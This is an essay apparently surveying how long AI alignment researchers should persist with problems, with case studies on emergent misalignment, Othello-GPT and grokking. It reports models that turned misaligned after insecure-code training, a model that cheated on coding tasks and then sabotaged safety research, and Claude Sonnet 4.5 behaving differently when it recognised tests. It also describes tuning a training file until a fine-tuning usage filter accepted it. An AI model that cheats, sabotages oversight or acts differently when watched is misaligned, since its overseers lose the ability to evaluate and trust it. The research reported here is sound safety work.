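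Weitzman also shows that a risky option can be worth trying first. In his example, a company can develop a safe technology that saves either 55 or 100, or a risky one that has a 20% chance of saving 240 and otherwise saves nothing. After costs and delays, the safe one is worth 55.5 by itself and the risky one 19.7. But if the company has time to develop both in turn, it should start with the risky one, because it can fall back on the safe one later. Starting with the risky one is worth only slightly more, 56.3 compared with 55.9 for starting with the safe one, and if there is time for only one, the safe one is better. Weitzman notes that a deadline makes less risky options more attractive, which matters to a newcomer with a one-year grant.

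His rule assumes that opening a box reveals exactly what is in it and that the searcher can't back out halfway. A test with 30% sensitivity reveals far less. Suppose each such test takes Ines a day and any new direction has a 20% chance of being sound, as hers did at the start. After one failure, the chance that her next test will correctly show her direction to be sound is 0.156 × 0.3, or 4.7%. For a new direction it is 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%. If she loses nothing by switching, she should switch at once, even though her old direction still has a 16% chance of being sound.

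Now suppose she needs two days to set up a new direction. Setting it up and running three tests would take five days and have a 13% chance of showing that it is sound, or about 2.6% a day. After three failures in her old direction, the next day of testing still has a 2.7% chance of showing that the old direction is sound, but after four the chance is only 2.1%, so she should stay until the fourth failure. Perez's reply suits a field with plenty of good directions that are quick to start. Bernstein's warning applies where each new project takes a lot of preparation and then gets stuck as well.

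Wu (2026), in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, finds the same pattern in a mathematical model of someone trying one approach after another. When the solver knows how difficult the problem is, she should stay longer with each approach if new ones are hard to come up with, and leave sooner if sound approaches tend to produce results quickly. Once she leaves an approach, she never returns to it.

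The best policy changes when the solver doesn't know how hard the problem is, because a failure may mean that the approach is bad or that the problem is hard. In one of Wu's examples, she starts out 75% confident in any approach and thinks the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is hard, sound approaches succeed at half the rate they would if it were easy. By the time she leaves her first approach, her confidence in it has fallen to 41%. She then spends just as long on a second, which also fails. This makes her think the problem is more likely to be hard, so her confidence in the first approach rises to 43%. She goes back to it and divides her time between the two before trying a third.

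A researcher who leaves an approach should therefore keep her code and notes, since later failures elsewhere may give her a reason to come back. But the solver in Wu's model has only one problem to work on, so the model doesn't settle whether a researcher should look for an easier problem, as Perez advises.

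## What do advocates of deep investigation tell researchers to do, and why?

Advocates of deep investigation want researchers to work out what the question is before testing answers to it, and they expect this to take months or years. Any calculation about a failed test depends on knowing what would count as a pass, and they think nobody knows this yet for the most important questions in alignment.

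### What it means to be confused

The nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) built its research around this idea. In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018) calls the work "deconfusion", by which he means making it possible to think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense by accident.

His example is infinity. At ten, he wondered how eight plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if he subtracted infinity from both sides, which would leave eight equal to zero. The best mathematicians of 1700 were confused in the same way. By twenty he was no longer confused, because he had learned the concepts that Georg Cantor and others had worked out since 1700. Cantor compared infinite collections by pairing off their members, and by that definition adding eight members to an infinite collection doesn't change its size. More careful arithmetic wouldn't have helped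 the ten-year-old, because his mistake was to treat infinity as an ordinary number.

Soares thinks people are still confused in this way about what it means to aim an AI system at a task. A program that plays Go considers only the board, so it seems safe in a way that a system reasoning about the real world might not. But he can't say exactly what "reasoning about the real world" means. Ancient hunter-gatherers did it without knowing any physics, and he can't explain why their picture of a forest full of spirits counts as a model of reality when a chessboard doesn't. He suspects the question itself is confused.

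MIRI's researchers considered logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements, a success. Soares cared less about the algorithm than about the fact that a few years earlier nobody could have written down any such method, even in principle.

MIRI still wanted to experiment quickly. Its new projects involved writing software to test the researchers' intuitions, and they wanted to repeat those tests rapidly. But Soares doubted the value of improving robustness scores on current systems, because he expected that even great progress there would leave AI too opaque to align. He drew an analogy to evolution, which produced human brains by trial and error. Natural selection favoured whatever spread people's genes, yet people ended up with goals of their own and invented birth control. Developers could likewise improve a system's score at every step and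 still end up with a system that pursues something else.

Soares also expected the work to be serial, because some confusions can't be cleared up until others have been. If so, a large team can't finish it much faster than a small one.

### Working on a question nobody can state

Benson-Tilsen thinks researchers have barely begun on basic questions such as what values are. He tells them to doubt their own concepts, including truth and goodness, and to doubt each of their ideas for alignment until they find the fundamental reason it can't work. He says newcomers already defer to other people on questions that determine what they will study, usually without noticing. But he is impatient with people who just ask "aligned to what?", because that is often the easiest assumption to question, and asking it can be a way to avoid hearing what an experienced researcher is trying to explain.

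When a proposal fails, Benson-Tilsen wants researchers to draw a very broad conclusion and then argue against it. For example, someone who has studied a chess program for a long time may decide it is too simple to teach her much about minds. She should then consider whether the same is true of everything that isn't mind-like. Steinhardt also looks for the reason behind a failure, but Benson-Tilsen generalises much further and accepts that he will be wrong more often.

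Alex Turner, who posts as turntrout and later joined Google DeepMind, worked in a similar way as a PhD student. In *How I do research*, posted by the end of 2019, he described choosing a problem that seemed important or secretly confusing and staring at it alone. He ignored what others had written because he assumed that most work in such a young field was confused, which he wouldn't have assumed about physics. He made drastic simplifying assumptions and removed them later. He also avoided putting his thoughts into mathematics too early, because he said doing so produces only "useless mathy sludge". Once he had a solution, he looked for a case that broke it, worked out why it broke, and tried again instead of settling for a patch.

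One problem Turner worked on was how to stop an AI system from causing large side effects, such as vases broken by a cleaning robot. Existing work measured impact by how much the state of the world changed. Turner says he made one flawed attempt, then went to a library and stared at a whiteboard until he wrote down a new equation, which measured how much an action changed the agent's ability to get what it wanted. A bomb that explodes in an empty desert changes the world, but nobody minds, while a bomb in a city ruins people's lives.

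The resulting method, attainable utility preservation, penalises an AI system for changing its ability to achieve a range of randomly generated goals. It worked in tiny grid worlds and later in a larger, more chaotic game. Experiments with the old definition could have helped him measure changes in the world more accurately, but they wouldn't necessarily have shown him that he was measuring the wrong thing.

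### Why researchers look away

Andy Matuschak, a designer and researcher who used to work in the technology industry, says the habit of "running to make an idea happen as soon as it seems tractable" keeps people from thinking deeply. When he sits with an idea for longer, he often finds a deeper version of it.

Matuschak (2022), in *Cultivating depth and stillness in research*, traces his habit of turning away from difficulty to three causes. His years in industry had taught him to expect steady progress, so slow work felt unrewarding and he would turn to reading papers or building a prototype. He also feared that he wasn't good enough, and making something visible relieved the fear. And he gave in to the habit more readily when he treated a problem as a task to complete than when he was curious about it. He could look busy for weeks without getting closer to understanding the problem.

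He is writing about design research, and he happily runs experiments when he has a precise question. To find out how long to work between breaks, he randomly chose an interval of 25, 35, 45 or 55 minutes each morning for 40 days. He was about twice as likely to record shallow focus with the longest interval as with the shortest.

In *Principles of Effective Research*, Michael Nielsen advises physicists to look for messy areas, an idea he credits to the physicist Steven Weinberg. Textbooks on general relativity, for example, were hard to follow for a long time because they didn't have quite the right definitions. Most people avoid such subjects, so Nielsen thinks someone who stays with one has a good chance of finding a concept that simplifies it.

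A researcher also needs to know the subject firsthand. Chris Olah (2021), in *Research Taste Exercises*, calls this "research intimacy" and says theoretical knowledge can't replace it. He has seen people try to pick the perfect problem or have a brilliant insight before doing any practical work. He suggests first helping with someone else's project or doing a few short ones.

Olah also says that good judgement about problems develops slowly. Testing an idea properly often takes months, so a researcher finds out only a few times a year whether she chose well. He suggests quicker, less reliable feedback, such as asking a mentor to rate a list of ideas from 1 to 10 or watching what happens when other people try ideas she has had.

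### Does the argument hold?

These writers differ in their methods, but much of what they say fits one argument:

1. The most important questions in alignment are not yet well posed.
2. Quick tests can answer only well-posed questions.
3. It takes long, sustained attention to pose a question well.

If all of this is true, a researcher who insists on quick tests will never reach the most important questions.

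Soares's examples show that some basic questions are badly posed. Whether they are the most important questions depends partly on what kind of AI people build. Turner worked on side effects from 2018 to 2022 and made the question much clearer, but it mattered less than he had expected. At the time, he thought advanced AI would come from robotics and reinforcement learning in simulated games. By October 2024 his worries about vases seemed "quaint" to him, because a robot running on a language model would probably understand that its owner wanted the vases left intact. He wondered whether it might be enough to ask an AI agent to check with its user before doing anything drastic.

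The claim about quick tests is the weakest part of the argument, because experiments can also help researchers find the question. Michael Faraday, one of Soares's own examples, stayed with a confusing subject for a long time and ran experiments on it throughout. He discovered many electromagnetic phenomena by following an intuition he couldn't express mathematically, and he filled hundreds of pages with laboratory notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read Faraday's work and put it into a few equations.

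John Wentworth (2022), in *Principles for alignment agency projects*, warns against "blind empiricism", in which researchers catalogue patterns without any idea of what they are looking for. He thinks a rough story is enough to guide them, even if it turns out to be wrong, and that most of the work is making its vague concepts precise. A commenter replied that theorists can be blind too, either by accepting any story or by becoming so fond of a neat definition that they stop seeing what it leaves out.

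The evidence that posing a question takes sustained attention comes mostly from people describing their own minds. Benson-Tilsen, for example, says he has room for about 0.7 of a serious inquiry, and that with extra effort he can investigate one thing for months or years, but definitely not two.

Researchers can study a subject for years and still change how they see it. In early 2022 another researcher, Quintin Pope, asked Turner why neuroscientists, who know about the brain's reward system, don't wire up their own brains to stimulate it. Within days Turner suspected that Pope's approach to alignment was broadly right. The question changed his view of the field more than his recent years of proving theorems had, although he might not have seen its importance without those years.

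### 281 theorems and a mistaken assumption

Those theorems illustrate a serious objection to deep investigation, which is that a researcher can spend years building on a false belief without anything correcting it. Turner wanted to prove that agents with very different goals would tend to seek power. He defined the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals:

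POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here R is a randomly chosen reward function, and V* is the most reward an agent could expect to collect starting from state s. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent gets that reward whatever it does next.

Suppose one state leads only to shutdown, while another lets the agent choose among three other permanent outcomes. Each outcome's reward is independent and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The formula then reduces to the expected reward of the best reachable outcome, which is k/(k + 1) when k outcomes are reachable. The state that leads to shutdown has a power of 1/2, and the other has a power of 3/4. If the agent can choose among all four outcomes, shutdown is the best choice for only a quarter of the reward functions.

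Turner proved much more general results of this kind, and NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, highlighted the paper in 2021. In 2024, he was proud of the 281 theorems in his thesis but troubled that they treated reward as the agent's goal. Developers use reward to change a model during training, and the model needn't end up pursuing reward. A theorem about agents that maximise reward may therefore be little help in predicting whether trained models will seek power. Turner sometimes fantasises about retracting the paper so that it stops misleading people.

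A proof guarantees that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but it can't show that the assumptions describe real AI systems. *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective* partly answers this concern. It argues that although good feedback from the real world is harder to get in theory than in experiments, there is enough for steady progress if theorists explore data and build up their intuitions gradually. Theorists can also propose and break solutions quickly, which catches proposals that fail by their own standards. But Turner had made this practice part of his method and still kept the assumption for years.

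Still, Turner and Pope rethought the standard arguments, as Benson-Tilsen would recommend, and found what they saw as glaring problems. Turner, reflecting on his PhD, said he should have stopped both projects "way earlier". He had kept to problems with clear boundaries because it felt good to prove new theorems, so it seems that theorists, too, can limit themselves to the problems that are easiest to work on.

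Turner has added a notice to the account of his method on his website, saying that as of 2024 he no longer works this way, though he doesn't necessarily renounce it. He doesn't explain why there, but elsewhere he gives three reasons for switching to empirical work at the end of 2022. AI was moving quickly and he wanted to make a concrete difference. He was tired of arguing with people on LessWrong. And a colleague, Andrew Critch, had persuaded him that he would convince more people by doing something they couldn't do. Only the first reason has much to do with how long research takes, and none implies that his old method couldn't work.

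His next success came much faster. In January 2023 he was studying a network that had learned to reach cheese in a maze. His first idea for interpreting it produced a "cheese vector", an adjustment to the network's internal activity that made it ignore the cheese. After seeing this work in only a few mazes, he gave the technique a 60% chance of being a big deal for language models. It inspired dozens of papers, although he and a colleague later failed to improve the benchmark scores of Google's Gemini model with it.

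### When no result comes

Deep investigation may also produce nothing. In 2017 MIRI began looking for new foundations for building AI that would be easier to align than AI trained with current methods. According to MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares judged that the project had "largely failed". He couldn't tell whether the team had carried it out badly, the subject was too difficult, or the theory was wrong. Because MIRI kept most of this research private, outsiders can't easily find out why it failed either. MIRI stopped partly because the work was going too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive.

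Soares had favoured privacy partly because early scientific work has often come from isolated people, who can develop new ideas without constantly translating them for others. But MIRI reported that living and working together during the pandemic had helped its staff get feedback faster and run more experiments on decisive questions. As a result, they changed direction more often, and the biggest change was leaving the 2017 programme. In *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update*, the organisation expected to put policy and communications ahead of research because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to progress fast enough.

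One employee, commenting on *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, thought the research push of 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet even though it produced essentially nothing. That view can be reasonable, because if twenty people each have an independent 5% chance of solving a central problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The group's chances are worse if they all share a mistaken assumption. Each person still has a 95% chance of failing, so the field may benefit from more people taking this bet than would be wise for them individually.

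Benson-Tilsen warns that people who work on problems that others find hard to understand should expect less funding and recognition, and fewer mentors and collaborators. He tells them to keep the option of leaving. If someone finds these drawbacks too great, he would rather they say so than take a related job and convince themselves that it addresses the hard part.

Benson-Tilsen has suggested to about ten people that they find a job, think about alignment from scratch for five hours a week, and do more if they make progress. He isn't sure this has worked for anyone, except perhaps a few people who ended up at MIRI, including himself. Perez thinks even 20 hours a week is too little for a beginner's empirical project. Thinking needs no code and few meetings, so five hours of it may accomplish more, but Benson-Tilsen suspects that people tend to adopt their employer's opinions instead of thinking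 from scratch. He thinks a proper test would mean paying newcomers to investigate for one to four years. Most who try notice fairly soon that they are getting nowhere, but he admits that some may need to persevere, and he has no clear way to tell which ones.

Nielsen wants beginners to start with small, tractable problems. He compares those who attempt only the hardest ones to a novice pole vaulter who sets the bar at five metres and learns nothing from failing. He recommends committing to a difficult problem in steps. A researcher might prepare one lecture on it, then several more if the first goes well, and then a review article. The mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov did something similar, so that he would have useful lecture notes even if he never solved the problem. Benson-Tilsen, by contrast, starts beginners on complete proposals for safe AI, because they might otherwise just move the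 difficulty from one component to another.

### The people who stayed and failed

Famous examples of persistence come from people who succeeded. Andrew Wiles spent years on Fermat's Last Theorem and proved it. Nielsen asks readers to imagine that Wiles had worked on it for decades and failed. Far fewer people would tell his story, and nobody would use it to encourage students. Faraday's story has the same limitation. Such cases show that long investigation can work, and sometimes how it works, but not how often. Estimating that would also require counting the people who worked on a problem just as long and found nothing.

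Olah raised this problem himself. Christian Szegedy, a machine learning researcher, had told him that most of Szegedy's best work began with ideas everybody called useless or uninteresting. Olah thought there was a lot of truth in this, but warned about survivorship bias and suspected many PhD students would struggle to set their own agenda from the start.

The first failure on Olah's list is becoming too attached to one research direction. People often start on a problem because of their circumstances and then find it hard to leave. He recommends that researchers spend a week or two, every year or two, listing the most promising alternatives and asking which one they would choose if they were starting again. This would take at most about 4% of their time.

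In the summer of 2019, a fellow researcher, Daniel Filan, suggested that Turner do something like this by putting together a picture of the whole alignment problem. Turner felt unready and told himself it made more sense to read more papers first, which he later called a rationalisation. He began his work on power-seeking that autumn and continued until June 2022.

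## What happened when researchers stayed with a result they could not explain?

Some researchers have kept investigating a single result they could not explain, rather than a large open question. Three of these investigations succeeded, and the researchers recorded roughly how long they took. In late 2024, Jan Betley noticed that a model he had trained to write unsafe code also generated alarming opinions about people. Neel Nanda found a simple representation of a game board inside a network where another team's simple tests had failed to find one. Earlier, Nanda, Lawrence Chan, Jacob Steinhardt and others had worked out how a tiny network does arithmetic.

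### A rejected training file

In October 2024 Betley's team had just submitted a paper on whether language models can describe habits they picked up in training. They could have published it soon afterwards but decided to strengthen it with more experiments, and Betley had a backlog of failed ones. In one, he had wanted to fine-tune a model to write code with security holes and then ask it whether it knew what it was doing. OpenAI's fine-tuning service had rejected the training file because too many examples broke its usage policies.

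Betley removed examples that looked suspicious, such as those with a variable called "evil_payload", but the service still refused the file. He then asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to score each example from 0 to 100 for how suspicious it would look to a layperson, and searched for the highest score he could allow without the file being refused. He halved the range with each upload, so he could find that score in about seven uploads.

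While chatting with the resulting model, he asked how aligned it was with human values. It rated itself much lower than the original model had rated itself. He still doesn't know why he asked, since the experiment was about code. His colleague Anna Sztyber-Betley suggested asking for a napalm recipe, and the model refused. They then asked it for three thoughts about humans and AIs, and after more attempts it gave a clearly misaligned answer.

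A rule of dropping projects early would have ended this work when the service first rejected the file, and the rejection did stop it for a while. But Betley learned nothing about models from that failure, because the experiment never ran. The napalm request could also have ended the work, since someone who treated it as the decisive test would have concluded that the model was fine.

Betley could also have missed the effect by asking too few times. The final wording of the three-thoughts question gets a misaligned answer only about 5% of the time, so someone who asked it ten times would have a 40% chance of seeing at least one. He doesn't remember his original wording, but he is sure he didn't ask close to a hundred times. He thinks the team was very lucky, though he says a colleague might have found the effect another way.

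### From an odd answer to a finding

*Emergent Misalignment*, a set of conference slides by Betley, Tan and colleagues, calls its finding "a coincidental discovery". The researchers then investigated it more systematically. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which a user asks for simple code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without mentioning it. Then they asked the model questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Some answers praised Nazis or recommended that AIs enslave humans.

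The team then had to find out which part of the training data was responsible. Owain Evans, who directs TruthfulAI, the nonprofit where Betley works, explained in his talk *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that the effect disappeared when they trained on secure code instead. It also nearly disappeared when the code was insecure but the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class on computer security. So insecure code alone wasn't enough to produce the effect. It seemed to depend on the assistant quietly harming someone who trusted it.

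The researchers also compared the model with one they had trained to accept harmful requests. The insecure-code model behaved quite differently and mostly refused such requests, so its puzzling refusal to help with napalm turned out to be typical.

The convenience of OpenAI's service mattered throughout. Betley says it was very easy to use, which helps when a researcher keeps changing an experiment's design. Betley also says the effect was much stronger in GPT-4o than in any open model the team tried. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a later follow-up, names GPT-4o and one open coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, as the two models that showed it most clearly. A team limited to small open models might have run the same experiment and seen almost nothing. The service could also easily have prevented the discovery. The effect is very weak with 2,000 examples instead of 6,000, so a slightly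 stricter filter would probably have left Betley with too little data to notice it.

Each question to the finished model took seconds. The work as a whole took longer but was still quick for a deep investigation. Betley spent the first month after the October deadline on other things, and the paper came out in February 2025, so the team went from the first odd answer to a published finding in under four months.

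It helped that the result was so unexpected. Evans told Qureshi (2026) on the 80,000 Hours podcast that he knew of no theory that had predicted it, and that people his team surveyed without revealing the answer didn't expect it either. In *How I Think About My Research Process*, Nanda counts telling an interesting anomaly from a boring one as part of research taste. Few anomalies come with this much evidence that they are interesting, and the team could run the survey only after finding this one.

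### Did the depth come from one team or from many?

The original group kept studying the effect, and by April 2025 Evans was presenting results in which GPT-4.1 was misaligned more often than the older GPT-4o. The group also found the effect in base models, which developers have trained only to continue text, so it didn't depend on the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. In one test, 58% of a base model's answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, compared with under 3% after training on secure code. When the researchers labelled the speakers as two users, rather than a user and an assistant, the figure for insecure code fell to under 6%, so the model seemed to have learned something specifically about the assistant's character.

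Other researchers quickly followed up on the result. In *Emergent Misalignment & Realignment*, Tennant, Timm and colleagues reproduced the effect in smaller open models, using dangerous medical advice as well as code. They did this in the final project week of a training programme for alignment engineers. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* gave other researchers three new datasets that produced the effect more reliably. Small models trained on them were misaligned 40% of the time and coherent 99% of the time, compared with 6% and 69% before. One of these models had only half a billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

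Researchers at OpenAI examined the affected models with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into a small number of more readable features. They found features that resembled misaligned characters, and one for a toxic character predicted the effect best. Before misbehaving, a reasoning model they studied sometimes wrote that it should adopt a "bad boy persona". Researchers at Anthropic replaced the artificial dataset with training close to the company's own. They let a model learn to cheat on coding tasks, and it then tried to sabotage safety research.

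As findings accumulated, some people began to doubt the measurements. Most teams had copied the original method, in which a second model acts as a judge and scores each answer for alignment and coherence. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, a class project at Georgia Tech, found that this method overcounted misaligned answers. A model trained on fiction would answer a serious question about scuba diving with a rambling story, which the judge marked as misaligned. Betley replied that this matters less to someone who only wants to know whether the effect exists, since they can read the answers themselves. But overcounting matters a great deal to anyone claiming that one model shows the effect more than another.

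Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found a more misleading error. They trained a model on risky financial advice until it was misaligned, then on safe advice. It recovered within 40 examples and seemed to resist later attempts to corrupt it. Then they noticed that their safe answers were much longer than their risky ones. When they matched the lengths, they could misalign the recovered model again. Earlier work had also linked the onset of misalignment to a sudden internal change, but they found that the two didn't consistently occur together. They tested only one base model, so this is a reason to check the earlier findings rather than discard them.

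In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) built a stricter test of about 3,200 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour. They excluded items on the same subject as the training data and compared most of the trained models with others trained on good answers to the same prompts. Those comparison models showed almost no misalignment, so the basic effect doesn't come from the test questions. But two models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in quite different ways, which the usual single percentage doesn't show.

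Nobody has a full explanation yet. Evans suspects that it is easier for a model to become a generally bad assistant than one that is malicious when writing Python but decent otherwise. Domingues and colleagues list this as one of several competing explanations. Some researchers emphasise the intentions that the training data imply, while others emphasise the training process itself.

So many teams did most of the deep investigation. The first group spent months on the result, while the field has now spent almost two years on it, and a newcomer could add something in a week because the original effect was clear and easy to reproduce. But Domingues and colleagues point out that each explanation rests on a different mixture of models, data and training methods, so nobody can test one against another. A single team that stayed with the problem might have kept those fixed.

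### Sixteen failures with one cause

The second case began with a failed test. For *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random games of Othello, in which two players place black and white discs and flip each other's. The training data contained only lists of moves, not the board or the rules. After training, the model's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, and the team wanted to know whether it was tracking the board.

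They used probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a fact from a network's internal activity. A linear probe can only add up the network's internal numbers, each multiplied by a fixed weight. A nonlinear probe can combine them in more complicated ways. The probe had to classify each square as black, white or empty.

Li and colleagues' best linear probe was wrong about 20.4% of squares, not much better than the 26.7% for a network with no training. They tried all eight layers of two trained models, and the sixteen error rates ranged from 20.4% to 24.3%. Someone with a strict stopping rule would have concluded that the model didn't represent the board and moved on. Li and colleagues tried nonlinear probes instead, and the best was wrong about only 1.7% of squares. They then altered the model's internal activity so that the probe's output matched a different position, and the model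 began to predict moves that were legal in that position. The model did represent the board, but they inferred that the representation had no simple linear form.

This bothered Nanda. He explains in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that the methods seemed too powerful, because a strong enough probe can compute the board on its own instead of reading it from the model. Much interpretability research also assumes that models store facts linearly, so a real exception would have been bad news. Chris Olah predicted that there was something linear underneath, while Martin Wattenberg, one of Li's co-authors, thought the representation was truly nonlinear.

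Nanda started by playing Othello against a computer for up to an hour, because he didn't know the game. He made plots, looked at the model's attention patterns, and got stuck. Then he changed the last move of one game and traced which parts of the network responded. This led him to a single neuron, and he looked at the moves that activated it most in a sample of 50 games. On some turns it activated when one square held a white disc and the next held a black one, and on other turns when the colors were reversed.

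That gave him the idea that Othello-GPT, which predicts moves for both players, might be recording whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, rather than whether the disc is black. His instinct was to check more neurons first, but he was late for work, so he skipped this and trained a linear probe on black's turns only, where "mine" always means black. The probe was almost perfectly accurate.

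A little algebra shows why the original probes had to struggle. Let t be +1 when it is black's turn and −1 when it is white's, and let m be +1 for a disc that belongs to the player to move and −1 for an opponent's disc. A disc is black exactly when t × m = +1. A linear probe can't multiply t by m. It can only compute a score such as

αt + βm + c,

and call the disc black when the score is positive. Black discs occur when t and m are both +1 or both −1. Both scores must be positive, and they add up to 2c, so c must be positive. White discs occur when t and m have opposite signs. Those two scores must be negative, and they also add up to 2c, so c must be negative as well. No choice of weights can satisfy both conditions.

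Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) repeated the comparison properly in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. Wattenberg had expected the opposite answer. The lowest error rates at any layer were as follows.

| Probe | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: black, white or empty | 20.4% | 25.0% |
| Nonlinear: black, white or empty | 1.7% | 1.3% |
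| Linear: mine, yours or empty | not tried | 0.4% |

They could also change the model's representation of the board by adding a single vector at each layer. The model's predictions averaged 2.7 errors against the altered board without the added vector and 0.10 with it, slightly better than the 0.12 from the more elaborate nonlinear method.

All sixteen failures therefore came from probing for colour. Testing more layers or more models in the same way wouldn't have helped, just as Ines gains nothing from five experiments that share a fault. A close look at one neuron did help, though many newcomers would think something so small wasn't worth a project.

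Nanda's investigation was deep in the sense that he kept asking why, but he got his main results in about 20 hours over two and a half days, mostly through quick plots and small interventions. Writing them up took much longer. He could get results that quickly because Li and colleagues had released their model and code, and because he already had a lot of practice at reading networks. He says he has no idea whether beginners should copy his pace, and he thinks he was pretty lucky with this project.

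Researchers still can't explain everything the model does. Late in a game, it often computes the legal moves before it fully represents the board, perhaps because a simpler rule is enough when few squares are empty. The broader finding has more support. Yuan and Søgaard tested seven language models in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* and concluded that all of them learn the layout of the board.

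### Three weeks with a network that adds

Nanda had gained some of that practice by studying a puzzle called grokking. A small network trained on a third of all the sums of a certain kind first memorises them and does worse than chance on the rest. If researchers keep training it on the same sums for a very long time, it suddenly starts getting the others right.

The sums were modular additions, which work like adding hours on a clock, here one with 113 hours. 100 + 50 comes to 37, because the count returns to zero at 113. There are 113², or 12,769, possible pairs of numbers, so a third of them is about 4,250. Nanda reasoned that a single-layer network should be small enough to reverse-engineer completely.

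Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found that the network turns addition into rotation. It represents a number a as a turn of a/113 of a circle, combines the turns for a and b using standard trigonometric identities, and then checks each possible answer c by turning back by c/113. If c is right, it ends up where it started. The score for each answer is a sum of terms of the form

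cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

where k is a whole number that sets how fast the network goes round the circle. Every term reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer.

The network uses about five values of k. A single value would barely separate the correct answer from some wrong ones. With k = 1, for example, an answer that is off by one scores 0.9985, almost the same as the correct answer's 1, but with k = 40 it scores −0.61. The wrong answers that score nearly 1 differ from one value of k to another, so only the correct answer scores high on every value the network uses.

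Once the researchers knew the method, they could look for it during training. They measured how well the network did with only the parts of its internal activity that the rotation method uses, and then without those parts. They found that the network first memorises its training sums, then gradually builds the rotation method while still relying on memory, and finally removes the memorised answers. The improvement looks sudden in the test results, but the rotation method starts forming long before it. Nanda has several guesses about why the last step is so abrupt, and says the paper doesn't settle it.

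On Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, Nanda said it took him a week and a half of staring at the weights to see what the network was doing, and another week or two to refine the answer. He now finds the method obvious, but stresses it was "emphatically not obvious in foresight". He doesn't say how long each check took, but with a network this small, most probably took minutes at most, so he would have spent the weeks working out what to check.

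Someone who switched after being stuck for a week, as Liu and Gillespie say people typically do, would have left three or four days before the answer came. A two-week limit would have been just long enough, but Nanda couldn't have known that at the start.

*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric method in a diffusion model, a type of network that generates images. But *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that networks without attention, the component that moves information between positions in the input, can learn modular addition in other ways. Nanda also learned that a researcher at DeepMind had independently come up with the rotation method, so finding it didn't require one uniquely persistent person.

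### What three successes can show

The cases show that a researcher can be stuck and still be close to an answer. Roughly a weekend of patience was enough for Othello-GPT, about three weeks for grokking, and under four months for emergent misalignment. These are far shorter than the years Benson-Tilsen recommends for fundamental questions, and in all three cases the researchers learned through many small, quick steps. A newcomer could do the same without giving up most of a one-year grant.

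Each case also had a definite result to explain. Othello-GPT predicted legal moves, the small network added correctly, and the insecure-code model answered differently from the one trained on secure code. Chan, by contrast, spent his failed projects on methods he only hoped would work. The three cases are therefore better evidence for staying with a result that keeps recurring than for staying with an attractive idea. Even then, the explanation may be dull, as it was when Rao and colleagues traced a model's impressive recovery to the length of its answers.

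As with Wiles's proof, these successes can't show how often staying with an anomaly succeeds. Suppose a hundred researchers each spend three weeks on one. The best three stories will sound much the same whether three researchers succeed or sixty do, but the field will have spent a hundred weeks per success in the first case and five weeks in the second. Two of the three stories here also come from one person, who went to Othello-GPT partly because the same approach had worked on grokking.

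Nobody can count cases of the opposite mistake either, because an anomaly that somebody noticed and dropped rarely leads to a paper. Betley worries that other people have come just as close to something interesting and missed it because they were less lucky.

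## Was Google DeepMind's interpretability team right to set shorter horizons?

Nanda had his best-known successes by staying with a puzzle, but the team he now runs has chosen to be less patient. In Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), he and seven colleagues announced that they had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks and would work on problems where they could measure progress sooner. They had spent much of 2024 on one tool, the sparse autoencoder, and felt they had learned far less than they should have. Their experience is good evidence that they were optimizing the wrong metric, but weaker evidence that they had stayed with their question for too long.

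### North Stars and proxy tasks

Fully reverse-engineering a network means explaining everything it computes, much as Nanda and colleagues did for the small network that adds. The team still considers this far out of reach for large language models. It now starts from a "North Star", a goal that would help AGI go well, and looks for a proxy task, an objective task that researchers can measure today and that should track progress on the goal. The team wants its work to be useful within about ten years and gives extra weight to work that would help if AGI arrives in two to five years. Researchers can still follow their curiosity, but after a fixed period, ideally two weeks, they have to look for a proxy task that confirms what they think they have found.

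The team's main example comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic compared the model's internal activity on two prompts, one suggesting a test and one suggesting a real user. They then subtracted the difference from the model's activity while it worked, and the rate rose to about 8%. The North Star here is to stop future models from behaving differently when tested, and Sonnet 4.5 was the best available stand-in for them. In a talk the day after the announcement, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda stressed that the method was crude and said that ambitious reverse-engineering had not helped with it.

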